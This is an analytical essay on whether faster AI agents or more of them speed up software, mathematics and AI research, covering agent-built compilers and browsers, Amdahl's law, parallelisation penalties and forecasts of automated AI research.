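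Carlini tried hard to remove some of these defects but mostly failed because fixes kept breaking other things. He had given earlier models the same project. One of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This suggests that the model's ability mattered more than the size of the team.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. Lattner says AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important. He also expects AI to take over much of the work of rewriting and translating programs.

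### Cursor's browser

The browser is harder to judge than the other two programs because Lin gives no cost or test results. His account is more useful on how to organise agents. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and 20 agents got only as much done as two or three.

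By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of two or three with 20 workers corresponds to a serial share of 30 to 47 per cent. The lock itself made agents wait for each other, so building a browser may involve much less serial work than that.

Cursor replaced the locks with a system that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent read it. Agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a complete feature. Cursor next divided the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without consulting the others. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. This let hundreds of workers add to the same code with few conflicts. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands.

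The browser can display real pages, but not well. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), which reposts comments by Willison, mentions a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon on Google's homepage. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thinks he may have been off by three years. He calls conformance suites, existing tests of whether a browser follows web standards, "the cheat code" for building one. Lin's account shows that agents can write a million lines in a week, but he doesn't report how many of these tests the browser passes, so it is unclear how much of a browser the agents completed.

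### Machine-checked proofs and the rest

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, a measure of computation rather than elapsed time.

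The average also leaves out the problems that produced no published result. If the model spent three hours on every problem, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families of related results. But like METR's 1,000 mathematics problems, these problems don't depend on each other, so the total doesn't show that the model completed a long serial task.

Individual results are better evidence about serial speed, if they are correct and OpenAI has described the process accurately. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-agent claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

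About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results. Mathematicians have to check the other 216 or so by reading the arguments, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the collection, and nobody knows how many errors remain.

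International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, and that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. Reviewing the unformalised proofs could take thousands of times as long as the model took to write them.

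A Lean check greatly reduces the work of checking a proof. Mathematicians no longer have to look for a wrong sign in the middle of it, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. Techno-Science also says that Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important.

Every result in an earlier collection, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, has a Lean proof. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to write the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI says the tokens for finding the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 per result. That price doesn't include writing the manuscripts or translating the arguments into Lean. The manuscripts total 249 pages, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean versions have no unproved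 steps.

Translating a finished proof into Lean can be easier to divide among agents than finding the proof. A long proof usually relies on smaller results called lemmas. In Lean, an author can state a lemma, write "sorry" in place of its proof, and use it elsewhere straight away. Different agents can then prove different lemmas at the same time. But if someone has stated a lemma wrongly, the parts that rely on it may have to be redone.

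### Why lines of code are a poor measure

A program's length is a poor measure of how hard it was to produce. The Bun port and the browser each have about a million lines. The agents on the Bun port read and wrote about 79 billion tokens, most of them from rereading stored text. Lin says only that Cursor's agents used "trillions", which is at least 12 times as many. Cursor also had agents move its own product from one interface framework to another. They added only about a quarter as many lines as the Bun port, but took more than three weeks.

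Agents can also write more lines than a program needs. Carlini found that they often wrote new versions of functions that already existed, so he had one agent look for duplicates and merge them.

A program is intricate when its parts constrain each other. A program that converts 1,000 unrelated file formats could be a million lines long, but a programmer working on one format could ignore the other 999. By contrast, Carlini's agents failed at a small part of the compiler, the part that produces the 16-bit code a PC runs when it starts Linux. This code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the code their compiler produced took up more than 60. The limit applies to the code as a whole, so the agents couldn't meet it by getting each piece right separately. The compiler uses GCC for this part instead.

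A single line can also matter more than thousands of others. In the Bun port, an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder where the original used 2,048, and nobody replaced it before the merge. This cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

The number of rounds that had to follow one another would be more informative about serial speed than the number of lines. Bun's 135 test builds are a rough indication of this number, though some overlapped or covered only part of the tests. Lin and Carlini don't give comparable counts.

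### Translation and original design

Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, and the port began about five years after he started writing it. By then, he and his team had decided what the program should do and how its parts should fit together, and had written tests for much of it. The agents could translate the files in almost any order because they didn't have to make those decisions again.

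Someone designing a new program often has to build one part and try it before deciding what the next should do. If this takes 40 rounds of one day each, the design takes 40 days, however many agents are available. Translating the finished program into another language requires none of those rounds, so we can't infer from the speed of the translation how much faster the agents would have completed them.

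Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people undersell the Bun port when they dismiss it because the agents had an "oracle" to compare against. He thinks AI can produce and refine very complex software if people direct it properly and give it a way to verify the result. The C compiler partly supports this, because its agents wrote new code rather than translating an earlier version. But people can't finish the tests for a new kind of program until they have decided what it should do, and those decisions may be most of the serial work.

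Research often has no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents had no equivalent of Bun's test suite or Lean to catch mistakes before they finished. Software can quickly detect that an experiment has crashed, but a researcher may have to read the whole paper to see that the experiment was the wrong one to run.

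## Research programmes as long serial tasks

A research programme is usually a chain of rounds, because the result of each experiment helps researchers decide what to try next. Suppose a programme takes a year, with 26 rounds that each require a week of human work and a week of waiting for an experiment. Researchers who work 50 times as fast would finish in about 26.5 weeks, because the experiments would still take 26 weeks. Researchers who work at normal speed but choose experiments well enough to need only 13 rounds would finish in 26 weeks. Researchers who do both would finish in about 13 weeks.

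Most of the debate about faster research concerns research on AI, because better AI could speed up the work that produces still better AI. Experiments in this field are long computations. As Trammell points out, more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of its released models, and the rest to experiments. Anyone who needs a finished model still has to wait for its final run. Many of the other experiments could run at the same time if the researchers already knew which ones they wanted.

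### More researchers or faster ones

Economists often assume that N times as many researchers make progress N^λ times as fast, where λ is between 0 and 1. The shortfall from N is called the parallelisation penalty, and it is larger when λ is lower.

| Researchers multiplied by | Progress if λ = 0.4 | Progress if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50 | 4.8 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 16 times | 63 times |
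| 1,000,000 | 251 times | 3,981 times |

With λ at 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers multiplies effective research effort by only about five. If the original researchers each worked 50 times as fast, effective effort would rise by the full factor of 50, because there would be no more people to coordinate than before.

That comparison assumes that nothing else delays the fast researchers. If experiments that can't be sped up take a tenth of the time, researchers who are 50 times as fast make progress only 8.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. If the experiments take a fifth of the time, progress is 4.6 times as fast, slightly less than with 50 times as many researchers at λ = 0.4. So the advantage of speed over numbers depends on how much of the research time is spent waiting for experiments.

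The penalty arises because researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating, and wait for results they need. A growing field may also have to hire less able people. That wouldn't apply to copies of one AI system, so the penalty may be smaller for AI researchers than for people. But identical copies may be more likely to have the same ideas.

Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI researchers. The teams of up to 16 agents that controlled robot arms were about four times as fast as one agent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. In Cursor's first attempt at a browser, 20 agents got as much done as two or three, which corresponds to a λ of 0.23 to 0.37. Neither was a research programme, and Cursor improved its result by reorganising the agents.

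The choice of λ can change a forecast by years. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* estimates that a harsher penalty adds five years to the forecast of an earlier model of AI progress, if nothing else changes. But a harsh penalty also makes the eventual switch to AI researchers matter more. A laboratory can't make its human staff think faster, so it has to hire more of them and accept the penalty. With AI researchers, it could avoid much of the penalty by running fewer copies at a higher speed.

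### The slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies in a thought experiment to estimate the value of faster researchers. All three companies have the same total amount of computing, but their staff have very different amounts of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
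| Their ability | nobody above today's median | like a leading AI company | all world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Each researcher gets 50 years of working time out of one calendar year, so the chips seem slow to them. Ten million chips running for one calendar year do as much as 200,000 chips would do in 50 years. The factor of 50 includes a factor of about three for working around the clock, so the researchers are only about 17 times as fast as a person during working hours.

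The argument starts with SlowCorp, whose 800 people have a week and an enormous number of chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with 50 times as much serial time and a better and much larger staff. So AutomatedCorp should also be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. These estimates are for progress in algorithms, not AI progress as a whole.

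Someone who expects automated research to be hardly any faster therefore has to explain either why SlowCorp would be hardly any slower or why the two cases differ. To weaken the case for a difference, the thought experiment adds aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and have no researchers better than our median. For them, a company like NormalCorp would be the fast automated one. They would be wrong to argue that extra speed would be useless because computing was the limit, and we can't be sure that we aren't in their position.

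One objection is that companies may already balance their spending, so that the last dollar spent on chips gains them as much as the last dollar spent on staff. Today's mix could then be unusual, with less to gain from shifting it in one direction than to lose from shifting it in the other. But the amount of computing per researcher has changed enormously without stopping research. Researchers in 2025 used more than ten million times as much computing as those who trained AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, in 2012. Companies also can't hire employees who think several times as fast, at any salary.

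A more damaging objection is that today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A normal training run for a leading model takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't complete one. But if AI research had always had plenty of chips and little time, researchers would have developed training methods that run on far more chips at once, and would have automated much of the work of choosing settings. A SlowCorp in that world would do much better than one in ours. The comparison based on today's methods therefore exaggerates how much SlowCorp loses, and so how much AutomatedCorp gains. The size of the exaggeration is very hard to estimate because it depends on how research would have gone in that other world.

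Other replies concern the division of work. A thousand research groups might each find the same 20 insights, and deciding what each group should do gets harder as the number of groups grows. One reader preferred an estimate of ten times to 20 for this reason. The λ of 0.4 was introduced to defend the thought experiment against this objection. It was described as about the harshest penalty in use and thought to come from studies of software engineering. Even with that penalty, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making everyone about five times as fast, which would give a factor of about 240 when combined with the 50-fold speed. An estimate of 20 already assumes that limited computing and other delays cancel most of this gain.

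Another reader suggested drawing research as a graph of dependent parts, as in the first section, and testing how the graph's shape affects the result. People who disagree about AutomatedCorp may be picturing different graphs, some deep and narrow and others wide with many ways around each obstacle, and nobody has measured the graph of real research.

The thought experiment is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but less useful for separating the causes of the speedup, because it changes the researchers' speed, number and ability all at once. Someone could agree that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times as fast and still not know whether most of the gain came from serial speed.

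### Forethought's model of automated AI research

A model from the research organisation Forethought separates the speed of AI researchers from their number. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so total research labour rises 900-fold. The model assumes that the company's computing stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. It covers progress in software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else that improves AI without more chips.

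In their simplest estimate of the initial speed-up, labour and computing contribute equally to research. Doubling the labour then multiplies the pace by the square root of two, because each researcher has less computing to work with. Only the number of copies incurs the parallelisation penalty, for which they take λ = 0.6:

speed-up = speed^0.5 × copies^(0.6 × 0.5)

The faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra copies a factor of 2.8, for a total of about 15. The same 900-fold increase in labour gives very different results if the company divides it differently between copies and speed:

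| Copies per researcher | Speed of each | Speed-up if λ = 0.6 | Speed-up if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | human speed | 7.7 times | 3.9 times |
| 30 | 30 times | 15 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 900 times | 30 times | 30 times |

The assumption of 30-fold speed is therefore important. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that agents were about 8.5 times as fast as freelancers on computer tasks that both completed. At that speed, with 30 copies per researcher, the formula gives a speed-up of about eight. Faster chips or a service such as Ultrafast could make the agents faster, but only while they generate text.

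The formula also assumes that labour can always partly make up for scarce computing. In the formula, 100 times as much labour makes research 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times as much makes it 100 times as fast, with no upper limit. If each discovery instead needs some minimum amount of experimentation, the gains stop once the experiments take up all the chips. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this assumption is important. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate from past data how well labour can replace computing.

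Davidson and Houlden got a wide range of answers from other methods. Five AI researchers estimated that such AI systems would speed up AI progress by between two and 20 times, with a geometric mean of five. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and computing for the rest, a fivefold speed-up means software progress would be ten times as fast. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the figure rose to 28. For the main simulations, Davidson and Houlden chose a range of two to 32, with a median of eight. They went below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements by then.

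What happens next depends on a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software supplies more AI labour, which improves the software further, but improvements also get harder to find. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is 0.3, the product of λ and labour's share of one half. With r at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. With r at 3.6, the top of their range, each takes 14 per cent less. With r at 0.4, the bottom of the range, each takes 37 per cent more, so progress slows after the initial jump.

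Their estimate of r starts from data on computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this figure because efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it again to about 4 for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the number of chips is fixed, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick up the easy improvements that come with each larger scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Since the result is close to 1, a modest change to any one adjustment could turn acceleration into slowdown.

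Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year or less, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten. These are years of total progress at the recent pace. For example, a year of software progress at eight times the recent pace would pass the three-year threshold. It would equal four years of total progress, because software has supplied only half the total.

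In the model, halving the initial speed-up doubles the time the whole process takes. By the formula above, the speed-up would halve if the AI researchers worked 7.5 times as fast as people instead of 30 times. The simple case would then give two years of progress instead of four. Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

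One version of the model accounts for training time. When AI progress speeds up, a company has less time to train each new model, so it has to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. For example, a tenfold gain could let it train a model in half the time with the equivalent of five times as much computing. Davidson and Houlden found that their overall conclusion still held in this version.

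### A ceiling on parallel research

In the model with exponent λ, each extra researcher adds less speed than the one before, but always adds some. With λ at 0.4, a laboratory needs 316 times as many researchers to go ten times as fast, and 100,000 times as many to go 100 times as fast. Trammell rejects this model in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026).

His model includes the limit, described in the first section, on how much research effort a field can absorb at once. It replaces research effort with whichever is scarcer, the effort itself or the "parallelization technology" for dividing it. If a field has 10,000 researchers but can use only 1,000 at once, the other 9,000 add nothing until the field finds better ways to divide the work. He gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of such technology, since they let one project use more computing.

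Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. That could change once a company can create AI researchers by running more copies, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If the technology for dividing work improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later.
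- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that whenever AI technology doubles, the number of AI researchers triples, but the next doubling takes twice as much effort as the last. The first doubling takes a year, and the field starts with just as many researchers as it can use.

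| Growth in usable researchers per doubling | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | two thirds | 3 years |
| 2.5 times | four fifths | 4.5 years |
| 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | four thirds | 50 years |

The number of AI researchers grows equally fast per doubling in every row, but a small difference in how quickly a field learns to use them determines whether the result is an explosion or a slowdown. Historical data on the number of researchers can't show which row applies, so Trammell thinks the usual evidence for an explosion is incomplete. That evidence can still count against an explosion, because if the quality of algorithms has grown more slowly than the effort put into them, AI research with fixed inputs won't explode in his model either.

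Trammell describes two bottlenecks in AI research: the number of experiments that must run one after another, and coordination among researchers. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Since new copies of an AI researcher need no training, he expects a large one-time improvement when they replace people, but after that the limit on coordination would still have to keep rising.

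He also thinks AI could speed up research in ways other than adding more copies. Each copy could become better at choosing experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed. The copies also won't leave to found a rival company. Although copies of today's models make very similar mistakes, developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

In Forethought's formula, the initial speed-up would fall from 15 to 5.5 if the 30 copies per researcher added nothing. Trammell's coordination bottleneck alone would therefore still leave a large speed-up, as long as the AI researchers really are 30 times as fast. The serial depth of experiments is a more serious limit for fast researchers, because they have to wait for results.

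Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Researchers would give the task to increasingly large groups of AI agents, all with the same deadline, and compare how much each group speeds up training. If λ were 0.4 at every group size, each tenfold increase in agents would produce about 2.5 times as much progress. If there were a ceiling, the gains would stop at some group size. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether that size increases.

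The fixed deadline is meant to separate two effects that are mixed together in past data. Progress can slow because too many researchers are working at once, or because the field has already made the easy discoveries. Groups that start from the same program and stop at the same time have the same possible discoveries to make, although a large group may still run out of easy ones before the deadline.

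The paper also proposes using past improvements to NanoGPT to estimate the longest chain of dependent discoveries, at least for one small problem. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, different people could have found them at the same time. If the second helps only once the first is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### The dispute over AI 2027

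*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Its milestones include a "superhuman coder" and then a "superhuman AI researcher". According to Davidson and Houlden, the scenario's supporting research estimates that the coder would speed up software progress by a factor of five and the researcher by a factor of 417. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup is possible only if no more than a fifth of the work stays at its old speed, and a 417-fold speedup only if less than 0.25% does.

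*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls the AI 2027 scenario the best-researched case for short timelines, but questions whether so little work would stay slow. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an exchange under the post, gives an example with 200 research activities. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly better at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, progress can't become more than 100 times as fast, and if they make up 5 per cent, the limit is 20 times.

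However, an AI system that chose experiments extremely well could need fewer of them, which would partly make up for the activities it can't speed up.

The main reply relies on one reading of the milestones, in which a system reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant ability does. On that reading, a superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best people at every research activity, so the ten slow activities can't exist. The remaining limits are the time and computing that the experiments need. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the scenario's authors said that its analysis already "takes those bottlenecks into account", but that the estimates were very uncertain. The same author accepted a separate criticism that such forecasts, like plans in general, tend to underestimate how long things take.

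A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, concedes that the original post misunderstood parts of the model, particularly the meaning of "superhuman AI researcher". The critic still finds the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but acknowledges that this could be a failure of intuition.

The reply is logically sound, but it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. If AI has to be superhuman at every activity before it reaches the milestone, the date depends on the last few activities it masters. Someone who expects AI to remain poor at judging which experiments are worth running should expect the milestone to come later. Once AI reaches it, Amdahl's law still limits the speed-up, but through the share of time spent waiting for experiments rather than the share of work that people do.

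How fast AI takes over the remaining activities also matters. If people's share of the work falls from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, the limit on the speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is a property of the equations and can't really happen. The result also depends on the full automation of software research, which the critic doubts will come soon.

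### Has AI research sped up?

Cunningham of METR and his colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Past data suggest that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

Under their condition, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is how much algorithms improve, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The second is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. The third, about 6.5, converts improvements in algorithms into ECI points.

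Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. One extra point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. That increase would improve algorithms by about 15 per cent, which would be worth roughly one further point.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably much too high, and that research as a whole speeds up less than the researchers do, since it also depends on computing. Kwa's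 estimate of 2.5 times would give 6 per cent per point, and the 1.4 to two times that technical workers reported in a METR survey would give 2 to 4 per cent.

This is fairly good evidence that AI progress wasn't accelerating by itself over that whole period, but weaker evidence about the present. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the entire fourfold increase had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would have been 19 per cent per point, above the threshold.

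The threshold itself is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and putting each into their formula, with research effort still tripling each year, gives different results:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

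With the highest estimate, even the current 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the formula assumes, which would mean that each unit of effort achieves less and would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, although this figure measures only what the company puts into research.

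AI seems to be getting better at choosing what to do next, which would shorten the chain of experiments. In a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence for acceleration. The comparison doesn't show how many experiments better decisions would save.

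Other evidence suggests the gains may come in bursts. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks everything up to a certain height, including apples that people had missed, and then can't reach any more. By this account, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. Running them for longer would add little until a better agent was available.

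Amdahl's law implies that progress can also stall if AI improves only some stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where software can check the result quickly, such as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where a test may require a long training run. AI could therefore become much better at optimising code without improving as much at other work.

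Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, was 8 per cent. These forecasts are more than a year old and predate much of the evidence above.

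Whether the feedback is strong enough and how fast it works are separate questions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting rise in research productivity. During that delay, a company may have to train a new model, test it and teach its researchers to use it. If each cycle makes research 20 per cent more productive and takes six months, productivity rises by 44 per cent in a year. If the cycle takes three months, productivity roughly doubles. A long training run or safety review can therefore slow the feedback even when AI researchers work almost instantly.

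AI companies could provide better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. Also asking how much more they would make if the same researchers worked twice as fast would separate the effect of serial speed from that of the number of researchers. In Forethought's formula, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.23 times as fast, while doubling their speed makes it 1.41 times as fast.
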